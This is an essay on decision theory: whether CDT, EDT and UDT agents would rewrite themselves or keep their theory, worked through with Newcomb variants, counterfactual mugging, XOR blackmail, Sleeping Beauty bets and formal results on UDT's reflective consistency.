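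As Arbital points out, the predictor has equally good information in both games. Both predictions concern the same program playing at 9 a.m., and both take her rewriting into account. The only difference is that at 7 a.m. she believes she can affect just one of them. She also doesn't need to know which games are coming. By the same calculation, she should cooperate with a selfish clone made after 7 a.m. and defect against one made before, even though the earlier clone will rewrite itself in the same way when it gets the chance.

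The formula for P-bot differs from UDT 1.1 in two places: it uses her beliefs at 7 a.m. where UDT uses her prior, and it uses do() where UDT conditions. The two-game example depends on the second difference. Counterfactual mugging, with $10 at stake on heads and $100 on tails, brings out both. The response she installs at 7 a.m. depends on when Omega scans her and on whether she has already seen the coin:

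| Omega's scan | What she knows at 7 a.m. | Value of installing "pay on heads" | What she installs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 a.m. | Nothing about the coin | ½ × (−$10) + ½ × $100 = $45 | Pay |
| 8 a.m. | The coin landed heads | −$10 | Refuse |
| 6 a.m. | Nothing about the coin | ½ × (−$10) = −$5 | Refuse |

In the second row, the scan happens late enough for her to influence it, but she already knows she is not in the case where Omega pays. In the third, she doesn't know how the coin fell, but she can't influence the prediction. A UDT agent whose prior gives the coin even odds pays in all three.

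### Where the cut-off falls

The agent cares whether a prediction is causally downstream of the switch to P-bot, and clock time is only a stand-in for this. So it is only approximately right to describe P-bot as UDT for everything after 7 a.m. and CDT for everything before. Arbital describes son-of-CDT in roughly this way, with "logical decision theory" in place of UDT. Logical decision theory is a family of theories on which an agent chooses as if she controlled the output of her algorithm.

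If the predictor first looks at the agent at noon, but works from a backup of her program made at 6 a.m., then installing a new policy at 7 a.m. can't affect the prediction, even though the prediction comes five hours later. P-bot therefore takes both boxes. According to Arbital's *Son of CDT*, the successor acts as if it controls only things that are correlated with its choices and causally downstream of its creation. It can come to cooperate with someone who inspects its new code, but it has no reason to cooperate with a stranger whose behaviour resembles its own for reasons that predate the switch.

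Soares and Fallenstein's retro blackmail problem shows how this could cost an agent money, though a defender of CDT might be content with it because what happened before 7 a.m. is past. In the problem, a researcher has a copy of an agent's original source code and can release a virus that will do $150 million of damage to each of them unless she pays him $100 million. He dislikes risk, so he releases it only if he is confident that she will pay. After he obtains the code, but before he decides, she has a chance to modify herself so that she would refuse. He takes this into account when he predicts whether she will pay.

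If agents with her original code accept the modification, the researcher can work that out and will leave them alone. But the CDT agent treats his model of her as a separate agent whose choice she can't affect. Let q be the probability that the modelled agent rejects the modification. If it does, the virus is coming, and the modification will make her refuse to pay and lose $150 million instead of $100 million. If the modelled agent accepts, no virus comes and her own choice makes no difference. She therefore estimates that the modification costs her q × $50 million. Soares and Fallenstein note that q can consistently be 1, and that she would then pay $49 million to avoid being modified. She rejects the modification, the modelled agent does the same, and the researcher collects his $100 million.

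She would turn down the offer even if it came before the researcher had seen her code. The code he will read was written before she made any choices, so building a successor would not change it. Anyone who obtains her original program can put her in this position.

A commenter on the essay *Can You Control the Past* concludes from this neglect of earlier correlations that a CDT agent has no real way to fix itself. That is true by the standard of someone who wants the $2,000,000, but no available policy would have caused a better result by her own standard at 7 a.m.

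She may be able to avoid the cut-off if the predictor runs a detailed simulation of her. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) studies agents who give some probability to being inside such a simulation. For a simulated agent, one-boxing causes the predictor to fill the box. Let s be the probability she gives to being simulated, and suppose she cares about the money that the real player receives. One-boxing then gains s × $1,000,000 and costs (1 − s) × $1,000 in expectation, so a CDT agent prefers it whenever s is above about 0.1%. The same reasoning applies at 7 a.m. If she might be the simulated agent choosing a successor for game A, her choice could cause the 6 a.m. prediction, and she would install one-boxing in both games. But if she is sure that the predictor only analysed her code, without running anything she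 could mistake for herself, she has no reason to set s above zero.

### Does building a successor change the prediction?

Some people dispute that a CDT agent would build in the cut-off. Their objection usually starts from an agent with a simple goal, such as making paperclips. The agent can keep control itself, hand control to a successor with the cut-off, or hand control to a successor that follows a logical decision theory without exceptions. This last kind of successor will win more money in Newcomb's problem and so make more paperclips. According to the objection, if a CDT agent chooses whatever causes the most paperclips, it should build that successor.

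The answer depends on whether building a successor causally affects the prediction. If the predictor examines the successor after it exists, building a one-boxer causes the box to be full. But both candidates one-box in that game, so it gives her no reason to prefer the one without the cut-off. The candidates differ only when the prediction doesn't causally depend on which one she builds, as in game A. There the successor without the cut-off ends up richer, because the predictor foresaw that she would build it. But she doesn't count this as an effect of building it. She holds the 6 a.m. prediction fixed, so in her view that successor gives up $1,000 for nothing.

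The objection therefore works only if creating a new agent makes the predictor revise an old prediction. Newcomb's problem has no such rule, though another game could. Calling the act "building a successor" rather than "rewriting herself" also makes no difference, because CDT evaluates both by their effects.

The objector is right about one special case. If the agent is certain that nobody has any information about her, or correlation with her, from before 7 a.m., she is indifferent between P-bot and a UDT agent whose prior is her own 7 a.m. beliefs. If she gives even a small probability to an earlier scan, she prefers P-bot.

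### Whether the successor would replace itself

Suppose that at 8:30 a.m., after both scans and before either game, P-bot can also modify itself by moving its cut-off to a different time.

If P-bot moved its cut-off forward to 8:30, the new program would treat the 8 a.m. scan as already fixed and take both boxes in game B. A CDT agent at 8:30 would see this as a gain of $1,000. But P-bot still evaluates the change from the standpoint of 7 a.m., before the 8 a.m. scan. From that standpoint, a policy of moving the cut-off at 8:30 will cause the predictor to foresee two-boxing and leave the box empty, which costs $999,000, so P-bot declines. P-bot also declines to move the cut-off back to 5 a.m., because the new program would then one-box in game A as well, which from the standpoint of 7 a.m. is worth $1,000 less than keeping its current program.

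The same argument applies to later offers of self-modification. The policies compared at 7 a.m. already included every way of responding to such offers, including building any successor P-bot could build. P ranked best among them, and P-bot still uses the same standard of evaluation. If payoffs depend only on what the agent does or would do, no later replacement can beat P by that standard. This fits Arbital's description, in which the moment of the first rewriting keeps a special significance for all later generations, so any agents the successor builds will have the same cut-off.

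Son-of-CDT is therefore reflectively consistent on fair problems, although CDT is not. Whether it is also reflectively stable depends on how we treat ties. P-bot would approve a successor that behaves differently in situations to which the agent gave zero probability at 7 a.m., since those differences didn't affect P's value. Leaving such cases aside, it approves only successors that make the same choices. (If P-bot is nothing more than a table of responses, "approves" means only that the entry for each offer says to decline it.)

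The time at which a CDT agent replaces its decision theory permanently affects how its successor chooses. Suppose one CDT agent can make the switch at 7 a.m. and another at 8 a.m., and a predictor scans both at 7:30 for Newcomb's problem. The first agent's successor will one-box, and the second's will take both boxes. Each successor would keep its own rule, which counts against the idea that reflection leads all agents to a single theory.

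### When a CDT agent would keep CDT

In many situations, a CDT agent has nothing to gain from modifying itself. One is when the last relevant prediction has already been made, as with the patch for Newcomb's problem. Soares and Fallenstein give a parallel case, in which the agent would modify itself to cooperate with a copy if it could do so before being copied, but not afterward.

More generally, CDT gives her no reason to change in problems where a policy affects the world only through the acts it produces. Consider her last choice in a finite series. A policy's instruction for that choice matters only if the occasion arises, and then only through the act itself. The best instruction is therefore to do whatever has the best effects given what she will know then, which is what a CDT agent would do anyway. The same reasoning applies to the choice before it, and so on back to the first, so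 she gains nothing by choosing a whole policy in advance. Arbital describes these as the problems that followers of CDT regard as fair, and they are much the same as Yudkowsky's action-determined problems.

Whether a real situation belongs to this class can depend on the agent's abilities. In Parfit's desert case, the driver reads the agent's face, which shows whether she will pay, so her policy affects him through something other than the act of paying. Arbital considers a reply on behalf of CDT that an ideal agent would control her expression, which would make it one more act. She could then look sincere in the desert, refuse to pay in town, and have no reason to want a different decision theory. An agent without that control would want to become a person who pays.

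The argument that works backwards from the last choice also requires a last choice. Eve's payoff depends only on which pieces of apple she takes, yet she would gain by binding herself, because the series of offers has no last one to reason back from.

Arif Ahmed's book *Evidence, Decision and Causality* raises a harder exception. A common argument for taking both boxes is that you should not choose an act if you know that some identifiable alternative would leave you better off. According to Schwarz's *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory*, Ahmed argues that whatever supports this principle also supports the same principle for sequences of choices. In one of his puzzles, a Newcomb choice is followed by a bet on the prediction, and a CDT agent can then violate the principle for sequences.

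To see how, take a predictor who is right 99% of the time and who has already filled the boxes. After choosing, but before looking inside, the agent must take one of two bets. Betting that the prediction was right wins $2,000 or loses $6,000. Betting that it was wrong wins $6,000 or loses $2,000. Suppose she expects from the start to take both boxes, and so thinks the opaque box is almost certainly empty. She takes both, is then 99% confident that the prediction was right, and bets accordingly. Compare her result with that of taking only the opaque box and betting that the prediction was wrong:

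| Plan | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take both, bet "right" | $995,000 | $3,000 |
| Take the opaque box, bet "wrong" | $998,000 | $6,000 |

The second plan pays $3,000 more whatever the box contains. At the outset, with her probability for a full box held fixed at 1%, it is also the best of the four possible plans, so she would pay up to $3,000 to bind herself to it. Without binding herself, she can't carry it out, because once she has taken only the opaque box she will be 99% confident that the prediction was right, and betting against it will look foolish to her.

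In this case, no one will later predict her choices, and her policy affects her winnings only through her acts. Her plan fails because her first choice changes her beliefs about something it didn't cause, and she then bets according to those beliefs. In *More on dynamic consistency in CDT*, Schwarz finds that some forms of CDT allow plans that the agent could choose but not carry out, even when her basic desires are stable and she receives no relevant information about the world between choices. To be sure that a CDT agent would keep her theory, we therefore also have to assume that she learns nothing relevant from her own acts about things they don't cause.

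## When evidential decision theory would keep itself

An EDT agent who faces the same Newcomb choice and the same bet has no wish to bind herself. With a predictor who is right 99% of the time, she expects these winnings conditional on each plan:

| Plan | Expected winnings |
|---|---|
| Take the opaque box, bet "right" | $991,920 |
| Take the opaque box, bet "wrong" | $988,080 |
| Take both, bet "right" | $12,920 |
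| Take both, bet "wrong" | $9,080 |

She takes the opaque box and is then 99% confident that the prediction was right. Betting "right" is now worth $1,920 and betting "wrong" loses the same amount, so she carries out the plan she chose. Unlike the CDT agent, she accounts from the start for what she will learn from her first choice, because conditioning on a plan takes into account everything she would learn by following it.

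The timing of a prediction makes no difference to her either. In the games with scans at 6 a.m. and 8 a.m., she takes only the opaque box each time and collects $2,000,000 in total. At 7 a.m. she judges a possible successor by conditioning on installing it. Installing one that takes both boxes in game A would be strong evidence that the predictor expected this at 6 a.m., and would lower her expected winnings by $999,000. She therefore keeps EDT at 7 a.m., and would have kept it at 5 a.m. or 8:30. This assumes that her choice is still evidence about the prediction when she makes it.

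Critics compare such an agent to an ostrich because she seems to choose the act that brings good news over the act that improves her situation. Isaacs and Levinstein (2024) question this charge in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*. They argue that to work out how much utility an act would bring you, you only want to consider worlds in which you perform it, and the probability of a full box in those worlds is its probability conditional on the act. They admit that this can sometimes seem strange, because the act can't affect the box.

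Demski goes further in *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*. Suppose the results an agent expects if she were to perform an act differ from those she expects conditional on performing it. Demski claims he can then sell her a Dutch book, a set of bets she will accept although together they guarantee a loss. He concludes that EDT evaluates acts correctly. But he worries about Troll Bridge, a puzzle in which an EDT agent refuses to cross a safe bridge because she can prove, by a self-referential argument, that it would blow up if she crossed.

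### When updating costs nothing

EDT's difficulties start when the agent observes something before she chooses. To find out when they arise, let o range over the observations she might make, of which she will make exactly one. By the beliefs she holds beforehand, a policy π is worth:

> E(u | π) = the sum over o of P(o | π) × E(u | o, π)

Demski and colleagues use a sum of this kind to work out when a UDT agent behaves as if she had updated. It also gives a sufficient condition for an EDT agent to keep EDT. Suppose her policy makes no difference to how likely each observation is, and her prospects after an observation depend only on how she responds to that observation:

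> P(o | π) = P(o)
>
> E(u | o, π) = E(u | o, π(o))

The value of a policy is then:

> E(u | π) = the sum over o of P(o) × E(u | o, π(o))

Each term now contains only one of her responses, so she can maximize the sum by maximizing each term separately. P(o) doesn't depend on what she does. The best response to o is therefore the act a with the highest E(u | o, a), which is the act EDT recommends once she has seen o. By choosing after she updates, she carries out a policy that is also best by her earlier beliefs, and no successor can offer her more. (As before, payoffs must be fair, and she must expect to update properly and to follow EDT without lapses.)

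Someone who reads a weather forecast before deciding whether to take an umbrella is in this position. Taking it after a bad forecast doesn't make a bad forecast more likely or change how her day would have gone after a good one. The ordinary Newcomb problem also meets the condition, because the agent sees nothing informative before she chooses. The sum therefore has only one term, and EDT and UDT agree.

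Her acts may still affect what she sees later. Opening a door, for example, changes what she sees but gives her no reason to distrust her later self. The condition fails only if her response to an observation affects how likely she was to make that observation, or how she would have fared had she observed something else. If her response affects only what follows, and the series of choices is finite, she can reason backward from the last choice as the CDT agent did.

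An agent who is certain the condition will always hold is reflectively consistent. She isn't reflectively stable, because she would be equally content with a UDT successor, which would pay in a counterfactual mugging that she is sure will never happen. If she assigns even a small probability to such a mugging, she prefers a successor that would pay.

Demski and colleagues show how updating can be harmless in one problem and harmful in another that looks almost the same. In their variant of counterfactual mugging, the coin is biased and the agent considers every possible bias equally likely. Omega lets her watch several demonstration tosses before the toss that counts. The stakes are again $10 on heads and $100 on tails.

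In version A, if the coin lands tails, Omega considers only what she would have done on heads after the demonstration she actually saw. Let h be the probability of heads that she estimates from the demonstration. A policy of paying after that demonstration is worth:

> −$10 × h + $100 × (1 − h)

This is positive if h is below 10/11, so a UDT agent pays below that figure and refuses above it. If she sees ten heads in ten tosses, her estimate is 11/12 and she refuses. Her response to one demonstration doesn't affect what she would get after another, so she loses nothing by updating on the demonstration.

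In version B, Omega considers every demonstration she might have seen. If the coin lands tails, Omega gives her the $100 with a probability equal to the total probability of the demonstrations after which she would pay. For a demonstration e with prior probability P(e), a policy of paying adds:

> P(e) × (½ × $100 − h × $10)

The ½ is the prior probability of tails, averaged over all the biases. Since h is at most 1, the expression is always positive, so a UDT agent pays even after ten heads in a row. Paying after that demonstration also raises her expected winnings after all the others. An agent who had updated on the ten heads would ignore those winnings and refuse to pay.

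An EDT agent does worse than this in both versions because she updates on the deciding toss as well as on the demonstration. Once the toss lands heads, she refuses regardless of what the demonstration showed.

### Where the condition fails

In the original counterfactual mugging, heads and tails each have probability one half whether or not the agent would pay. But paying on heads raises the value of the tails branch from $0 to $100, and an EDT agent who has seen heads leaves that branch out of her calculation.

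The transparent Newcomb problem violates the condition in a different way, because the agent's response to what she sees changes the probability of seeing it. If the predictor is never wrong, an agent who would take both boxes if she saw the large one full will never see it full. An EDT agent who foresees the game would therefore commit in advance to taking only the large box.

A case known as XOR blackmail has the same structure and costs EDT agents money they could easily keep. Suppose a house has a 1% chance of termites, which would do $1,000,000 of damage. An infallible and honest blackmailer learns whether the termites are there. He sends the owner a letter demanding $1,000 if exactly one of two things is true: the house has termites, or she would pay on receiving the letter. If the letter comes, paying means that the house is sound and refusing means that it is infested, so an EDT agent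 pays. Her policy has no effect on the termites and only determines when she gets letters. The two policies compare as follows:

> Pay: 0.01 × $1,000,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $10,990 in expected costs
>
> Refuse: 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,000 in expected costs

Before any letter arrives, she would give up to $990 for a way to make herself refuse.

An EDT agent isn't always worse off when the condition fails. Suppose Omega asks for $100 whichever way the coin lands, and then gives the agent $10,000 if she would have paid had it landed the other way. An agent who would refuse on both sides gets nothing, and one who would pay on both always gets $9,900. The condition fails because paying on heads affects what she gets on tails. But an EDT agent who sees heads can treat her own payment as evidence that she would have paid on tails, because she would have faced the same choice there with the sides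 swapped. She pays if this evidence raises the probability that she would have paid on tails by more than one percentage point. A CDT agent refuses, because she holds fixed what she would have done on tails.

In the problems where EDT loses, an EDT agent who can rewrite herself in advance chooses among policies by conditioning on adopting each one. Her successor, son-of-EDT, is close to a UDT agent whose prior is the beliefs she had when she rewrote herself.

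### Keeping to EDT on reflection

Some people would still act on EDT when such a case arose, and don't expect to change their minds. In *chantiel's Shortform*, the forum user chantiel questions whether we would really want to use UDT. In sufficiently extreme cases, chantiel would do what EDT recommends, and expects to still want to after unlimited thought with arbitrarily high intelligence and willpower.

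The case of the bomb in the left-hand box is a good candidate for one in which EDT would keep itself. William MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* uses it against Yudkowsky and Soares's theory, which, like UDT, recommends the left-hand box. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* describes a version in which the agent has a happy life, is the last person in the universe, and knows that no one will predict her actions again. Taking the box with the bomb can't gain her a reputation for consistency or any other future benefit. An EDT agent pays $100 for the other box and lives.

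If she starts reflecting after she sees the bomb, more intelligence won't change her answer. By then she believes that taking the left-hand box would kill her, so she has no reason to install a rule that tells her to take it. If she starts before the prediction, the odds favour such a rule, as they did for the UDT agent, and she installs it. So chantiel's prediction may well be right about reflection that starts after the observation, but it doesn't show that an EDT agent would keep her theory if she could have changed it earlier.

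It may also seem circular for an agent to judge decision theories by the one she already uses. If she uses EDT after seeing heads, she will conclude that EDT was right to refuse Omega, much as a CDT agent will conclude that causal reasoning was right. A critic would say she should ask which theory does best in the problem as described, which includes both heads and tails. But someone who thinks only the actual branch matters can reject this standard, because it already gives weight to the branch that didn't happen.

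Another of chantiel's suggestions is to leave EDT alone and change what the agent values. On this proposal, even a simple decision theory could produce good choices if someone adjusted the agent's terminal values, the things she wants for their own sake, to make up for the theory's faults.

Suppose someone splits an agent into copies A and B, who will live in separate, identical worlds. Each has a button. If A presses hers, A loses $1 and B gains $2, while B's button does nothing. Before the copies learn which of them they are, each expects pressing to bring an even chance of losing $1 or gaining $2, so under EDT both press. Once A learns that she is A, she presses only if she cares about B. Before learning who they are, both would therefore expect to gain from agreeing to care about each other. If they already care equally about both copies, A still presses after she updates, and neither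 has a reason to give up EDT.

This works smoothly because both copies exist. In counterfactual mugging, the agent who has seen heads would have to care about winnings in a branch that she believes never happened. An EDT agent who cared about those winnings would pay Omega, but many people would find her values at least as hard to accept as UDT.

### The calculator bet

EDT also loses money in Paul Christiano's calculator bet, which, unlike the earlier examples, involves no agent who predicts what others will do. An agent gives a mathematical statement X a probability of 50%. She consults a calculator that gives the wrong answer at random 1% of the time, and it shows "true". It seems obvious that she should now bet on X as if its probability were 99%.

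Now suppose the universe is so large that N copies of her face this choice, each with her own calculator. She cares about the total money they make, and her choice matches that of every copy who saw the same answer. Someone offers her a bet that pays $1 if X is true and costs $1,000 if it is false. This is a good bet only if the probability of X is above 99.9%.

She first updates to 99% on X. If X is true, 0.99N copies saw "true" and will bet as she does. If X is false, only 0.01N copies saw "true". An EDT agent therefore expects the bet to bring in:

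> 0.99 × 0.99N × $1 − 0.01 × 0.01N × $1,000 = $0.88N

She accepts, and would accept any loss below $9,801 for each $1 she might win. Her belief favours X by 99 to 1, and the number of copies who bet favours it by 99 to 1 again. Multiplying the two gives odds of 9,801 to 1, or a probability of about 99.99%. She has counted the calculator's answer twice, once through her belief and once through the number of copies.

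Before she consults the calculator, she can see that this is a mistake. By her prior, a policy of accepting the $1,000 bet whenever the calculator shows "true" is worth:

> ½ × 0.99N × $1 − ½ × 0.01N × $1,000 = −$4.505N

So she would pay up to about $4.50 per copy to stop herself from betting. The condition for harmless updating explains the reversal. If her own calculator had shown "false", the copies who saw "true" would still have followed the same policy, and she would still have cared about their winnings. In that branch, the policy is worth:

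> 0.01 × 0.99N × $1 − 0.99 × 0.01N × $1,000 = −$9.89N

So her response to "true" changes the value of the branch in which she sees "false". The average of $0.88N and −$9.89N is the −$4.505N she expected beforehand. If she follows EDT without updating her 50% prior, she counts the calculator's answer only once, through the number of copies, and bets at odds of 99 to 1.

The figure of 99.99% depends on which copies she takes her choice to be evidence about. Suppose the copies who saw "false" are offered the mirror-image bet against X, and she expects them to accept if she does. Then, whether X is true or false, 0.99N copies win $1 and 0.01N lose $1,000, for a total of −$9.01N, so she refuses. She also bets at 99 to 1 if she updates but cares only about her own winnings. She therefore makes the mistake only if she cares about other copies' winnings and takes her choice to be evidence only about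 copies who saw what she saw.

### Updating on one's own existence

If the agent drops the update, then, oddly, she bets on X at 99 to 1 while her belief in X stays at 50%. Anthony DiGiovanni argues in *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* that an EDT agent may still update and accept the resulting betting behaviour.

DiGiovanni is concerned with anthropic updating, which means revising your beliefs on the evidence that you exist and have certain observations. Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), a possible world gains weight in proportion to the number of observers in it who have exactly your observations. Under a rival rule, the self-sampling assumption, it gains weight in proportion to the fraction of its observers who have them. In the calculator case, both rules favour X by 99 to 1. A minimal version of self-sampling rules out only worlds in which nobody has your observations.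 Some copies see "true" whether or not X is true, so this version leaves the probability of X at 50%. DiGiovanni defends combining EDT with either of the first two rules.

The main objection to this combination is a Dutch book based on the Sleeping Beauty problem. On Sunday, experimenters toss a fair coin and put Beauty to sleep. On heads they wake her once, on Monday. On tails they wake her on Monday and again on Tuesday, and she can't tell the awakenings apart. They offer her one bet on Sunday and another each time she wakes:

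| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Sunday bet | +$17 | −$14 |
| Bet on each awakening | −$19 | +$6, twice |
| Total if she accepts every bet | −$2 | −$2 |

The Sunday bet has an expected value of $1.50. When she wakes, SIA gives tails a probability of two thirds, because tails produces twice as many awakenings like hers. Under EDT, she also expects to make the same choice at both awakenings, so she values accepting at ⅓ × (−$19) + ⅔ × $12, or about $1.67. She accepts every bet and loses $2 however the coin lands. Without the anthropic update, she would value the awakening bet at ½ × (−$19) + ½ × $12 = −$3.50 and would refuse it.

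DiGiovanni replies that it depends on whether she can commit on Sunday. If she can, then under EDT she should commit to refusing the later bet, and no one exploits her. If she can't, then when she wakes she believes tails is likely enough to make the bet worth taking. The sure loss is apparent only from her earlier standpoint, and an act that is no longer available can't count against the one she chooses. He cites Brian Hedden's 2015 defence of "time-slice rationality", on which we should judge the rationality of a person's successive stages much as we would that of different people. A group of people can predictably end up worse off without any of them being irrational.

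This may be a good defence of Beauty's choice when she wakes, but it gives up reflective consistency. On Sunday she would pay up to $3.50 to stop herself from taking the later bet. DiGiovanni accepts that an agent with this opportunity should become updateless relative to the beliefs she has when she makes the change. He denies only that someone who never had the opportunity should act as if she had taken it.

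DiGiovanni also rejects the assumption that we should judge beliefs only by the bets they lead to. To bet at 99 to 1 in the calculator case, a CDT agent needs a belief of 99%, while an EDT agent who cares about all her copies needs to stay at 50%. On that assumption, someone unsure which theory is right, or how much she cares about her copies, would have to adjust her beliefs about mathematics to suit her views about choice and value. DiGiovanni finds this bizarrely ad hoc. He thinks SIA and its rival should be judged as accounts of evidence.

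One critic replies with an analogy about mixing purple paint. One recipe adds red first and another adds it second, and a painter who follows both adds red twice and doesn't get purple. Likewise, Beauty can account for the number of awakenings in her probabilities or in her winnings, but counting it in both gives the wrong odds. DiGiovanni answers that SIA tells you what to believe and EDT tells you what to do, so they aren't rival recipes for the same thing. The critic can still point to the certain loss, but DiGiovanni denies that the goal was ever to match the best plan from Sunday.

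DiGiovanni adds that EDT doesn't always match that plan even without anthropic updating. In a case Vincent Conitzer published in 2017, two people with different but symmetrical information expect to choose alike, and a bookmaker can still exploit them. This weakens the Dutch book argument for giving up anthropic updating in particular, but it doesn't make EDT with the update reflectively consistent.

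The combination looks worse when the agent can create observers. Suppose she cares only about how much money a charity receives, and can either donate $10 or spend it on a lottery ticket with a 1% chance of winning $100. She can also arrange that, if she wins, someone will create 1,000 copies of her in exactly her present state of mind. By SIA, the probability that the ticket wins, given that she buys it and makes this arrangement, is:

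> (1,001 × 0.01) / (1,001 × 0.01 + 1 × 0.99) = 0.91

She therefore expects the charity to receive $91, and buys the ticket. The day before, when her state of mind was different from the one the copies will share, she expected the same arrangement to bring the charity only $1. She would then have given up as much as $9 of the donation to prevent the purchase. DiGiovanni admits that managing one's evidence this way is counterintuitive, but he doesn't think it raises a different kind of problem from the other cases.

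Another objection is that it would be odd if the correct way to form beliefs were one that almost nobody used. If most agents who can rewrite themselves stop updating in this way, most later stages of agents will descend from ones that stopped. DiGiovanni replies that those later stages have predecessors who bound them, but he has no such predecessors, so it is no surprise that different behaviour is best for him.

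The critic then asks why an agent's prior should date from the moment she rewrites herself. Someone who isn't yet sure about UDT could resolve today that, if she ever adopts it, she will use today's beliefs as her prior. On adopting it, she could reason that she would have made the same resolution at fifteen if she had known about the theory, and use her beliefs from that age instead. DiGiovanni sees no error to correct, because the choice would have been a mistake only from the standpoint of an earlier self who never faced it. On his view, an EDT agent who rewrites herself before Omega's coin lands will have a successor that pays on heads, while one who first gets the chance to rewrite herself after seeing heads will go on refusing.

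## The proofs that updateless decision theory keeps itself

CDT and EDT agents who can rewrite themselves early enough turn into something close to UDT agents. This doesn't settle whether an agent who already follows UDT would keep following it. In August 2024 Demski could only conjecture that UDT is reflectively consistent. In March 2025 Demski and colleagues published three theorems that support the conjecture, with a variant in an appendix. They call the proofs preliminary mathematical sketches.

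Most earlier work on such questions dealt with agents who act only on what they can prove. Such an agent would want a proof that whatever her successor proves is true. Löb's theorem implies that a consistent formal system can prove "if this statement is provable, it is true" only for statements that it can already prove, so she cannot get such a proof for a successor who reasons as she does. Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that this obstacle doesn't apply to agents who reason with probabilities, but he gave no positive result. In a comment under *Seeking Collaborators*, Demski writes that he has lost interest in the logical approach because results about probabilistic agents can be strong enough and their solutions look less suspicious.

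### Acts that change later acts

Demski and colleagues describe an agent by her policy and count her memories among her observations. Some of her acts are self-modifying, meaning that they fix how she will respond to certain other observations, regardless of her policy. Every self-modifying act has an imitation that looks the same from outside but changes nothing. For example, a robot that can alter its circuits with a soldering iron can also pretend to alter them.

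We find an agent's effective policy by replacing each self-modifying act with its imitation and writing into the policy the responses that the original act would have forced. If a forced response is also self-modifying, we repeat the procedure until no self-modifying acts are left. The effective policy produces the same outward behaviour as the original policy, without any self-modification.

Take counterfactual mugging, with $10 at stake on heads and $100 on tails. Suppose that in the morning, before Omega examines her or tosses the coin, the agent can either rewire herself to pay on heads or only pretend to. She has four policies:

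| In the morning | Planned response to heads | Effective policy | Value by her prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewire | Pay | Pretend, then pay | $45 |
| Rewire | Refuse | Pretend, then pay | $45 |
| Pretend | Pay | Pretend, then pay | $45 |
| Pretend | Refuse | Pretend, then refuse | $0 |

The proofs assume that every policy has exactly one effective policy. This rules out modifications that endlessly undo each other, and it prevents an agent from changing an act she has already performed. The proofs also assume that modifications always work and that the change a modification makes cannot depend on the agent's present policy.

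### One calculation for every response

Theorem 1 is about UDT 1.1, which chooses a whole policy at once. It assumes only policy fairness, a formal version of the fairness assumption. Policy fairness means that any two policies with the same effective policy have the same expected utility by the agent's prior. Under this assumption, a UDT 1.1 agent does not strictly prefer any self-modifying policy.

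To prove it, take any policy π that includes some rewiring, and write eff(π) for its effective policy. Since eff(π) contains no rewiring, it is its own effective policy. The two policies therefore have the same effective policy, and by policy fairness:

> E(u | my policy is π) = E(u | my policy is eff(π))

So for every policy that involves rewiring herself, the updateless agent has an equally good one that doesn't. In the mugging, she can get the $45 by pretending to rewire herself in the morning and then paying. An EDT agent can't count on carrying out that policy, because she would refuse to pay once she saw heads. Her options are to rewire, which is worth $45, or to pretend and then refuse, which is worth nothing, so she rewires.

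Theorem 1 is true but gives us little reason to admire UDT 1.1. Its proof never uses the fact that the agent maximizes expected utility. An agent who picked the policy with the lowest expected utility would also count as stable, since rewiring herself would give her no lower expected utility than imitating the rewired agent. The proof also works for P-bot, the CDT agent's successor, if its causal estimates satisfy policy fairness.

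Demski and colleagues object instead that the agent in the theorem never has to trust her other selves. A single maximization chooses every response, so in the morning she already knows what she will do on heads. Even if she repeats the calculation at each step, she does no significant reasoning about her other selves. Real agents can't work out in advance how they would respond to everything they might ever see, and have to do some new thinking when a situation arises.

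Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff had turned this into a requirement in 2013. Under their Vingean Principle, a result about self-trust must allow for an agent who can't predict what her later self will do and trusts that self for more abstract reasons. Some earlier mathematics also fails this requirement. Jessica Taylor, Paul Christiano and Benja Fallenstein found a way for Bayesian agents to hold hypotheses about themselves, but it relies on what *Seeking Collaborators* describes as a kind of prophecy, in which a computation can look ahead to the output of any computation, including its own.

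UDT 1.0 looks more promising here because the agent remains uncertain about her other responses, but that uncertainty can give her a reason to modify herself.

### When separate choices fail to fit together

In the two-button game, which pays $10 for green twice, $5 for red twice and nothing otherwise, a UDT 1.0 agent has to guess at her other press. Suppose that on the first occasion she can also rewire herself to press green on the second. Let q be her prior probability that she will press green then if she leaves herself alone, and suppose that her first press tells her nothing about the second. Her options on the first occasion are:

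| First act | Value by her prior | If q = ½ |
|---|---|---|
| Press green | $10 × q | $5 |
| Press red | $5 × (1 − q) | $2.50 |
| Press green and rewire | $10 | $10 |

If q is one half, she would pay up to $5 for the rewiring, even though she would have pressed green on the first occasion anyway. She gains from the rewiring unless she is certain that she will press green the second time. UDT 1.0 is therefore not reflectively consistent in general, because she wants to settle her two responses together, as UDT 1.1 would have done.

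A similar complaint arose about functional decision theory (FDT), Yudkowsky and Soares's theory, under which an agent chooses as if she were setting the output of her decision function wherever it is computed. *FDT Does Not Endorse Itself in Asymmetric Games*, a forum post, describes a prisoner's dilemma between an agent and her exact copy in which one of them is randomly made the guard and the other the inmate. Each learns her own role, and they can't communicate. The guard always gets 1 more than the inmate would in her place:

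| | Guard cooperates | Guard defects |
|---|---|---|
| Inmate cooperates | Inmate 3, guard 4 | Inmate −5, guard 6 |
| Inmate defects | Inmate 5, guard −4 | Inmate −1, guard 0 |

Under the published equation for FDT, the guard considers what would happen if her decision function returned "cooperate" on the input "guard". Her copy, the inmate, uses the same function on the input "inmate", but a function can return different answers to different inputs. Even if both answers come from a shared earlier computation, she holds the inmate's choice fixed, because the equation uses Pearl's do-operator, which cuts the link between her answer and its causes. Defecting gains her 2 if the inmate cooperates and 4 if not, so she defects. The inmate reasons the same way, and they end up with 0 and −1 when they could have had 4 and 3.

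Before the roles are assigned, always cooperating has an expected value of 3.5, and always defecting has an expected value of −0.5. An agent whose way of deciding leads her to defect would, if she foresaw the game, sacrifice up to 4 in expected value to change it. The post's author concluded that such an agent would convert to UDT.

A reader called Menotim then pointed to a footnote in Yudkowsky and Soares's paper, which mentions a preferred version of FDT whose function returns a policy instead of an act. With this version, the agent can compare cooperating in both roles with defecting in both, and she cooperates. The author accepted the correction and amended the post. The failure affects only the act-by-act form of FDT, and Dai made the same repair when he moved from UDT 1.0 to UDT 1.1.

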